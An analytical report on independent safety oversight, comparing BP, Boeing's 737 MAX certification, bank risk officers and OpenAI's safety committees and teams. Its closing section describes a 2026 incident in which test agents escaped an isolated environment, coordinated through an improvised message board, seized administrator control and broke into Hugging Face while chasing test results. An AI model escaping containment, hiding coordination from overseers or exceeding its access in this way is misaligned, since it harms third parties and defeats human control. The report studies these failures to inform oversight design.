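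In September 2010 Bob Dudley, the incoming chief executive, announced a stronger safety function called Safety and Operational Risk, whose head, Mark Bly, reported directly to him. EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division* reported that the function would hold operations to common standards, audit their compliance, intervene in any of BP's technical activities and have its own experts inside the operating units. According to Claims Journal's *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* (2010), a BP spokesman said Bly's role was stronger than that of earlier safety chiefs because his representatives could step in when a unit fell short of BP's standards.

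Bly's experts at a refinery did not work for the plant manager, and they could do more than advise. However, their function had only "defined intervention rights", according to BP's 2010 annual report, which Monteiro and colleagues quote. How much power such rights give in practice depends on what the definition covers and whether a manager can continue work while appealing.

As at NASA, the final appeal at BP was to someone with a stake in going ahead, the chief executive. After Texas City, the panel had recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board for five years, which would have given the directors another source of information.

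PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that the function was fully operational by June 2011. Bly told staff that he was "enthused" by its progress, but nine months was far too short to show whether major accidents had become less likely. Around the same time, BP also replaced its chief executive, began reviewing its incentives and split its exploration and production business into three divisions, according to Process Engineering's *New BP boss moves to tackle disaster-prone performance* (2010) and Claims Journal. Any later improvement could have come from one of these changes instead.

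Disasters are also too rare to be a good measure of safety. BP had two in the ten years to 2010. If they happened at random and the risk never changed, the company would still have about a one in seven chance of getting through the next ten years without another. Leaks and overdue inspections are common enough to reveal a change in risk sooner, provided that bonuses do not give managers a reason to hide them.

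## Boeing and delegated certification

At BP, the company's managers decided whether its plants were safe to run. In American aviation, an outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), makes the equivalent decision, and it must certify a new airliner design before airlines can use it. But the FAA lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the certifying on its behalf, so many of the people who exercise its authority are paid by the company it regulates.

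The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX through this system in March 2017. Two of the aircraft later crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. The main congressional account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The House report's chronology rests largely on Boeing's internal emails and documents and is harder to dispute than its judgments about blame.

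### How delegation works

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. The FAA has delegated some of these findings for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, some employed by manufacturers and some independent, and these delegates dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a program that authorizes experienced companies to appoint and manage the delegates themselves, and Boeing received this authority in 2009.

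The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a 2024 study of Boeing, states that, by law, a delegate acting for the FAA is distinct from the company and must act independently of it. But Boeing paid and supervised the delegates, so these embedded staff exercised the FAA's authority without financial or managerial independence in the National Research Council's sense.

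Delegates also had less direct contact with the FAA under the new program. Boeing managers and advisers passed information between delegates and the agency, partly to limit the number of inquiries its specialists received. Delegates could contact the FAA directly only on narrow technical questions. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that delegates used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, a check the engineer believed was gone.

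Boeing had about 1,500 delegates. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. That was about 60 delegates for every FAA engineer. The agency planned to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91.

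### Software that relied on one sensor

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was faulty, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

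Boeing had a financial reason not to draw attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. If the FAA required that training, Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines obliged it to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the cost could have approached $400 million.

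The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed what Boeing's employees knew about MCAS and a related cockpit alert, and how much of that information reached the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as the committee could find, though at least four delegates came to know of the test |
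| June 2013 | Employees decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system, and a delegate agreed | No evidence that the delegate told the FAA |
| December 2015 | A delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | No sign that the question left Boeing |
| March 2016 | Two program leaders approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | FAA test pilots knew, but the offices for Boeing oversight and pilot training did not |
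| June 2016 | After a test flight, a delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The delegate did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the sensors did not work on most of the fleet | A delegate accepted a plan to fix it in 2020 and did not tell the FAA |

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to a false activation within four seconds, so the first item alone should have cast doubt on the design.

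### Who could have stopped it

The delegates could refuse to find part of the design compliant with the rules, but had no specific duty to tell the FAA about a danger the rules did not cover. When the delegate raised concerns after the 2016 test flight, Boeing reviewed them, concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The committee accepts that the delegates did not always break FAA rules by staying silent. Their power to certify therefore did not allow them to stop the program over a hazard they had noticed.

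Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, could have refused the redesign. He told the committee's staff that he approved it without knowing that MCAS depended on one sensor, could activate repeatedly or had given a test pilot so much trouble. He had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

The FAA had the strongest power to stop the aircraft, since it could withhold the certificate. It initially kept the review of MCAS's safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. Hours after the MCAS redesign was approved, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The officials who agreed did not know that the redesign had made the system more powerful. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. It also noted that no central authority within the FAA oversaw the whole certification,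 which helps explain why the test pilots' knowledge never reached their colleagues.

The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash, but it waited until three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

Delegates had raised two of the most important dangers with their colleagues, but the warnings never reached the people with independent power to refuse approval. The committee thinks FAA specialists would probably have recognized that MCAS could overpower the pilots' other controls if they had known the details. But FAA managers might not have backed the specialists, because managers had overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favor on lightning protection for the 787 and on rudder cables for the MAX.

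### Pressure on the delegates

In November 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest, Boeing surveyed its delegates. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Teal and the MAX program's general manager told the committee's staff that they had known of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

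The survey measured perceptions, and delegates with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Without similar surveys from other manufacturers, it is also hard to say whether Boeing was unusual. Still, the FAA relied on these delegates to tell it what was happening inside the company, and a substantial minority of them were afraid to report interference with that work.

The FAA already knew that the delegates' loyalties could be a problem. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million to resolve a group of enforcement cases, some involving delegates who had represented the company's interests instead of the agency's. Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its delegation program would no longer advocate for the company, but the agreement did not change who paid the other delegates.

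Government employees also feel pressure from industry. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service said external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff responded, but the result suggests that making the delegates government employees would not have fully solved the problem.

### The case for delegation

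Defenders of delegation argue that a regulator cannot do all the certification work itself. The FAA has too few engineers, and the manufacturer's staff know the product far better. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. To replace Boeing's delegates, the FAA would have to hire hundreds of specialists, probably many of them from Boeing, who might lose touch with the technology after leaving the company. Aviation regulators in other countries delegate too.

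Defenders also point to the safety record. The FAA says deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent over about 20 years. In May 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told foreign regulators that the country had recorded one passenger death in ten years and 90 million flights.

This record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but it is weak evidence that delegation helped. Better pilot training, air traffic control and engines could have reduced accidents, and most flights during those years used designs that the FAA had certified long before. Boeing received company-wide delegation only in 2009, when much of the fall had already happened. Elwell's figure also covers only American airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes.

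The staffing argument is stronger, but it supports delegating routine work more than delegating the certification of a novel system that can push an aircraft's nose down. An international team that reviewed the certification for the FAA recommended more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas. That would keep most of the benefits of delegation if the FAA could recognize which parts of a design were critical, but it had failed to do so with MCAS, partly because of how Boeing described the system.

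### Boeing's reorganization

Boeing's board set up a committee in April 2019 to review how the company designed aircraft, and adopted the committee's recommendations later that year. All of Boeing's engineers would report up to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of the aircraft programs, and the chief engineer would report to the chief executive. A new Product and Services Safety organization would report both to the chief engineer and to a new safety committee of the board. The chief engineer would review all safety reports.

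These changes resemble the separate reporting line to the top that Hopkins recommended after BP's accidents. But the chief engineer now oversaw both the design engineers and the central safety organization, so a disagreement between them would go to one person, as it does at Naval Reactors. The safety organization could bypass the chief engineer by reporting directly to the board.

Boeing later changed how it managed the delegates. In 2021 it separated the administration of delegated work from the design engineers and business units. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to hear delegates' concerns.

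### What the 2024 panel found

Congress ordered an independent review of these arrangements in 2020. The panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, began work in March 2023. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. In February 2024 it published 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel concluded that the restructuring had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to interfere with delegates or retaliate against them. Managers could still affect a delegate's salary and place in the order of layoffs. Some delegates said their leaders had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. The company supervisors who influenced delegates' pay and careers also took part in the annual audit of the delegates' work for the FAA.

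Some of the reorganization existed only "on paper". Several engineers among the delegates had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. The written procedures also still described the old structure. Boeing could not give the panel any measurements showing whether its changes had made the delegates more independent.

Boeing had also created a confidential reporting portal, but many employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. What they told managers did not always enter the company's safety system, and a manager might investigate a complaint from within their own chain of command. Koenig (2024) reported that even employees who checked aircraft questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation.

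Boeing had changed its executives' bonuses only a little. Product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the annual incentive award for 2022, a smaller share than safety had in the bonus plan at BP's Texas City refinery. The two plans are not directly comparable, because Boeing's board also considered safety when it judged executives individually.

Some of the faults were the FAA's. FAA employees told the panel that their managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's delegates without consulting either. A delegate who resisted pressure from the company could therefore still be overruled by FAA managers. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

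### The door plug and the FAA's response

On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its review, a door plug came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight (AviationPros, *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*, 2024). A door plug is a panel that fills an unused exit. Nobody on the Alaska Airlines aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, but nobody recorded its removal, so nobody knew to check that the bolts were back. SUBSAFE's re-entry control is designed to close this gap.

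This was a manufacturing failure, so it provides little evidence about whether Boeing's engineers had become better at catching a design flaw like the one in MCAS. It does show the limits of the 2019 reorganization, which focused on engineers while production workers remained under pressure to deliver. The FAA panel did not investigate the accident, but it wrote that serious quality problems had made it more concerned that Boeing's safety messages were not reaching the whole workforce.

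In June 2018, before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's Renton factory, warned the general manager of the 737 program that exhausted employees were bypassing established procedures, and recommended a temporary halt to production. Pierson later testified that when he said the military would stop in such circumstances, the general manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson had no authority to order a halt.

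Since the crashes, the FAA has taken back some of Boeing's delegated powers and later returned part of them. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which clear individual aircraft to fly, for new MAX jets. It did the same for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations around the time of the door plug accident. It alleged, among other things, that to meet Boeing's delivery schedule, a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to approve a MAX the delegate had judged noncompliant.

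Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production, where they might find a missing bolt before a wall panel covers it.

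## Risk officers in banks

Banks allow something closer to an experiment than the BP and Boeing cases, where investigators could trace how warnings got lost but could not test whether a different organizational structure would have changed the outcome. Hundreds of American banks do similar business under similar rules, but before the financial crisis of 2007–08 they gave very different standing to the chief risk officer, the executive who oversees risk across the bank. At some banks this officer was among the five best-paid executives, while other banks had no chief risk officer. The crisis then struck all of them within months, so researchers can use share prices and bad loans to compare how they fared.

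In the three lines model, the chief risk officer belongs to the second line. A trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to make bets that usually earn a little and occasionally lose a lot, and the risk officer is supposed to restrain such betting. Safety chiefs at oil companies and aircraft makers have a similar conflict with line management. But banks make money by taking risks, so a good risk officer limits risk without trying to eliminate it.

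### Strong risk functions and large losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 publicly traded bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78 percent of the American banking system's assets in 2007. They used company filings to build a yearly index of the strength of each bank's risk management. Four of the index's six parts concern the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive officer, whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that oversaw risk: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

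The researchers combined the six parts into a single score, weighting them statistically to capture as much of the variation among banks as possible. Just before the crisis, scores ranged from 0.14 at Corus Bankshares to 1.27 at Wells Fargo. Citigroup, the largest bank in the sample, scored a below-average 0.48. The index is somewhat rough because the researchers often had to estimate the risk officer's pay. Companies disclose pay for only their five top earners, and the risk officer was usually not one of them.

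The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had 10.6 percent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Higher-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk 5.4 to 13.2 percent lower in the following year. That difference would reduce the average tail risk from 4.7 percent to between 4.1 and 4.4 percent, which is worthwhile but not enough to make a reckless bank safe.

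Over the whole period, the raw correlation between the index and tail risk was close to zero. The relationship appeared only after the researchers adjusted for size, profitability and other characteristics. Adjusting makes sense because large banks with big trading operations tend to have both more risk and stronger risk functions. But the long-run result then depends on whether the researchers adjusted for the right characteristics. In the crisis years, the relationship was visible even without adjustment.

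The index also doesn't record whom the risk officer reported to. It measures the officer's rank and the board's attention to risk. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the board's attention, while the officer's relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits. In the longer data, when they compared each bank only with itself in other years, neither measure alone had a statistically significant relationship with tail risk. The study is therefore better evidence for having a strong risk function as a whole than for simply promoting the risk officer.

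### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines risk officers' reporting lines. It uses 2006 data on 372 American banks and measures how their shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 38 percent. About one bank in eight had a risk officer on its executive board, and these banks' shares did no better than the others'.

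The researchers could find out whom the risk officer reported to at only 85 banks, mostly larger ones. At seven of these, the officer reported directly to the board, and at six, to the chief executive. The other 72 had no risk officer or one who reported to neither. The table compares the two small groups with these 72 banks, after adjusting for size, capital and other differences.

| Risk officer reports to | Banks | Share return over the 18 months | Profit in 2007–08, as a percentage of 2006 equity |
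|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 7 | 24 points higher | 9.5 points higher |
| Chief executive | 6 | 28 points lower | 16.6 points lower |

These differences are statistically significant and are what one would expect from Hopkins's argument about BP. Aebi and colleagues suggest that the chief executive wants growth and the risk officer wants to limit risk, so an officer who reports to the chief executive is listened to less.

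However, the effects are so large that they are hard to believe. The average bank among the 85 lost 26 percent, so an advantage of 24 points would offset nearly all of that loss. Few people would expect a reporting line to matter that much. With only seven banks in a group, one bank whose shares did 70 points worse would lower the group's average by 10 points. Statistically significant estimates from small samples also tend to be exaggerated, because only large estimates can reach significance. The direction of the result may well be right, but its size deserves little weight.

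Two other results suggest that access to a board helps only if the board uses it. Having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, but each additional meeting a year was associated with better ones. By the study's main estimate, a bank with a committee did better than a bank without one only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and committees met about four times on average. Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some analyses they did worse. Aebi and colleagues think boards may have pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. A risk officer who reports to a board like that still faces pressure for profit, even without reporting to the chief executive.

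### Do cautious banks choose strong risk officers?

A cautious bank might both avoid dangerous loans and appoint a powerful risk officer, so powerful risk officers and safer lending would be correlated even if the officers had no effect. Conversely, banks that plan to take large risks might hire powerful risk officers to manage them, which would hide some of the officers' benefit.

Ellul and Yerramilli found evidence of the first pattern. Some American banks lost heavily in Russia's 1998 financial crisis. Those banks did not strengthen their risk management the most afterwards, as we would expect if banks adjusted their controls to their risks. Their risk management scores remained lower than other banks' for the next decade. Banks seem to have fairly stable cultures, and the bolder ones have weaker controls.

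One way around this problem is to compare each bank with itself over time, which removes the effects of any feature of the bank that never changes. Tail risk was still lower after years when a bank's score was higher. But a new chief executive might cut risky lending and promote the risk officer in the same year, and researchers using this method would then credit the officer with the reduction in risk that came from the lending cuts.

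The researchers therefore looked for something that would change a bank's risk management without otherwise affecting its risk. They used the average improvement in risk management at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, reasoning that banks follow their peers regardless of their own appetite for risk. The relationship between risk management and tail risk remained. But similar banks also share regulators, competitors and investors, so whatever led the peers to tighten their controls could have made the bank more careful in other ways.

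They also ran a model in which a bank's past risk could affect both its current risk and its current risk management, and got the same result. The model's built-in check found no sign of a problem, with a p-value of 1, but this offers limited reassurance because the check loses power when a model of this kind uses too many variables as instruments.

Together, these tests make it less likely that selection explains everything. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only this, and say the two explanations are very difficult to tell apart. Aebi and colleagues had fewer ways to address the problem. They measured governance before the crisis, so the crisis could not have caused it, but they acknowledge having no valid way to rule out hidden differences between banks.

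### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the crisis, came closer to an experiment. It required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee of the board. Later Federal Reserve rules also required banks with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Because some banks already had these arrangements in 2010, researchers could test whether risk fell more at the banks that had to adopt them.

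*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compares 14 banks that had to create or improve a risk committee with 38 that already had a suitable one. Share price volatility fell sharply in both groups after 2010, but it did not fall more at the 14 banks that had to make changes. At banks that had to appoint a risk officer, volatility rose relative to the others by 23 percent of the typical level.

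That last figure is little cause for concern, because it rests on four banks. The banks that already had risk officers had also become riskier during the crisis, so their risk had more room to fall afterwards, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009.

The finished version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), likewise found no evidence that either requirement affected risk. The researchers describe 120 analyses, with different measures and comparison groups, in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of them, about what chance alone would produce, significantly higher in 14 percent, and not significantly different in the rest. Because the analyses reuse the same banks, they amount to far fewer than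 120 independent tests.

Making other banks appoint risk officers achieved little or nothing, as we would expect if cautious banks choose strong risk officers and the officers themselves do little. But the result also fits the view that only powerful risk officers matter. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted anyone with "risk" in an executive title, and could not tell from the filings whether that person had the required expertise or reporting line. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may give the officer little power. The study is therefore better evidence against requiring the post than against giving its holder power.

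Voluntary arrangements can also have little practical effect. Hines and Peters, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, studied financial institutions that chose to form risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic. But in a 2009 study cited by Ellul and Yerramilli, Keys and colleagues found that lenders whose risk managers earned a larger share of top executives' pay made mortgages that defaulted less often.

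Risk officers might even increase risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) argues that they encouraged banks to buy new and untested derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. The officers saw their job as getting the highest return for a given amount of risk. Kim Pernell, who wrote the paper with Frank Dobbin and Jiwook Jung, says in the American Sociological Association's summary that risk officers treated the bank's margin of safety as a waste of shareholders' money and used derivatives to bring risk up to the permitted limit. Other managers may also have become less careful once someone else was in charge of risk.

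This study has the same selection problem, since a bank planning to expand in derivatives might hire a risk officer first. Still, it shows that independence from the business is not enough if the officer shares its goals.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos Capital Management, which managed the fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, collapsed and defaulted on its obligations to several banks. Credit Suisse, then one of Switzerland's two largest banks, lost about $5.5 billion. Its board appointed a committee of four directors, who hired the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021) to investigate. The firm and its advisers conducted more than 80 interviews over three months.

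Archegos was a client of Prime Services, the part of Credit Suisse's investment bank that financed hedge funds and similar investors. Credit Suisse limited its exposure to each client and held collateral in case the client could not pay. It also had a risk department separate from the investment bank, so it formally had the independent second line of the three lines model.

Lincoln Daily News' *Credit Suisse's Archegos post mortem slams management* (2021) reports that the investigators found a "fundamental failure of management and controls" in the investment bank, and in Prime Services in particular, but no evidence of fraud. Bloomberg reported that the bank's systems had identified the risks, but Prime Services had "systematically ignored" them. Days before the collapse, the bank returned $2.4 billion in collateral to Archegos. If it had kept the money, the loss might have been closer to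 $3 billion.

*What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?* (Moharkan, 2021) quotes the finding that "both lines of defense" failed to control Archegos's breaches of its limits, because supervisors in the investment bank and in the risk department did not do their jobs properly. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster* describes a risk department that "wasn't tough enough" and a business more afraid of losing a client than of the danger the client posed. Unlike at Boeing, the rules covered the hazard, but the people responsible for the limits let the client exceed them.

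Senior managers might have acted, but they did not know how exposed the bank was until Archegos collapsed, as Hetzner (2021) reports in *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss*.

Responsibility within the business was also confused. Prime Services had two heads, and Euromoney says each believed the other was running the relevant business. British rules make named senior managers personally responsible for their part of a bank. But according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, Britain's bank regulator found that the London executives had tried to meet that duty through a service agreement with their American colleagues. Rickover would have said that delegating the work did not reduce their responsibility.

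A bank that pays for an investigation of itself benefits if the report blames people it has already dismissed. Credit Suisse removed nine executives and penalized 23 people in all, and the law firm's report largely supported that response. But British and American regulators later examined the case themselves and were just as critical of how the bank had run Prime Services.

One large loss cannot show that independent risk departments are useless, because the loans and trades they prevent rarely make the news. Other big banks also dealt with Archegos, and most presumably had separate risk departments, but Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street rivals. The banks probably differed in how firmly they enforced their limits, which nobody could have seen from an organization chart.

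## OpenAI's safety teams and committees

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gives its safety reviewers less formal power than Credit Suisse gave its independent department, which had limits to enforce but did not enforce them. OpenAI's reviewers advise on whether a model is safe enough to release, the chief executive decides, and the directors can reverse the decision. OpenAI has also broken up several teams it created to work on the dangers of advanced AI. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into another company's computers. The review procedure offered little protection because it was built around releases, and OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved.

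### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main safety framework. It covers three capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

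When a new model may have reached the High threshold for biology, staff run automated tests and put the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, such as trials by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

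The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI added that the group cannot "filibuster", so leadership may decide without waiting for it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, and could decline to reappoint a member who objected too often. The group does approve the company's descriptions of how each kind of harm could occur, and it decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear.

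The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, while the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In an earlier update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a stronger role for the committee, which "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

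| Body | Power over a release | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Advises | The chief executive or a designate |
| Chief executive or designate | Approves or stops | The board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews and can delay | Presumably the full board |
| Board | Can reverse the decision | Nobody inside the company |

Leadership holds most of the six powers set out at the start. It approves releases, and when it accepts the remaining risk, it is in effect granting a waiver. It also controls the requirements, because the advisory group can only recommend changes to the framework. One clause lets leadership relax OpenAI's safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

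Naval Reactors concentrates power in much the same way, but its director, unlike OpenAI's chief executive, does not have to attract investors or sell products. The framework also lets the chief executive delegate the decision to anyone, including the executive in charge of the product under review.

### The directors' duty

In 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the change, counts 20 concessions. It considers the most important to be the requirement that the corporation's directors consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits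 all of humanity.

This duty addresses a weakness researchers suspected in bank boards, which may have pushed for risks that shareholders liked. A director who votes to delay a profitable model can now cite a legal obligation. But the duty matters only when a dispute reaches the directors.

The safety committee is part of the Foundation's board, and its remit includes the for-profit corporation, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Zico Kolter chairs it. Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's center for AI standards, joined in September 2026 and will also be a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. The committee looks more independent than it did at its creation in May 2024, when its members included OpenAI's chief scientist and head of security (Carrier Management, 2024). But the Preparedness Framework, which predates the reorganization, refers to a single board,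 and OpenAI now has two.

### Four teams

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month and moved some members to other groups.

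The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research. When Leike left, he wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Unnamed sources later told reporters that OpenAI never supplied the promised share of computing power. Usage figures would easily settle that dispute, but they are not public.

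The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI that could match people at most work. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and its members moved to other teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and he did not think the company's leaders would dispute this. He also wanted more freedom to publish. His complaints were milder than Leike's, and he did not accuse OpenAI of denying the team resources.

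OpenAI also disbanded Mission Alignment, a team it had set up in September 2024 to explain and promote its mission. Press reports in February 2026 said the company had reassigned the team's handful of members and made its head, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI described this as routine reorganization.

The Preparedness team mattered more to releases because it supplied much of the evidence. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI made the team responsible for testing models, forecasting risks, running safety drills and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version prioritized continuous testing over drills. Around that time, the team's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post and became an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* said the company had consolidated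 "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group".

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage, says the team's duties were moving to other groups while the company prepared to go public. Both accounts could be partly true if a smaller team kept the name. It would be more useful to know who now writes the reports on dangerous capabilities, and whether those people answer to managers responsible for meeting a launch date.

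None of the four teams that OpenAI ended or shrank appears to have had the power to stop a release. But OpenAI may have lost people whose whole job was to look for danger and who had a senior leader to argue for them. Safety researchers who move into a product team also report to that team's managers.

OpenAI's argument for spreading safety work across the company resembles Bowman's case for "mainstreaming" safety at Naval Reactors. But Bowman also kept a small group of safety analysts, partly to remember past problems. The three OpenAI teams lasted about two years or less, which was too short to build up that kind of memory.

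### The incident of May to July 2026

OpenAI tests how well its models can carry out cyberattacks to decide what safeguards they need. It runs these tests in an environment isolated from the internet, using agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Between May and July 2026, agents in training and testing got around the isolation. They left messages for one another on an internal service, shared what they learned and reached the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private information.

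Nobody told the agents to do this. They were trying to get good results on their tests, some of which may have had no solution, and they went looking for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the intrusion.

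The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 shows how many chances the staff had to intervene.

| Date | What staff noticed or did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access | The agents' activity continued |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a cyberattack test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
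| July 5–6 | After the agents' activity crashed the service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control, and rebuilt it | Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its announced security breach had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible |
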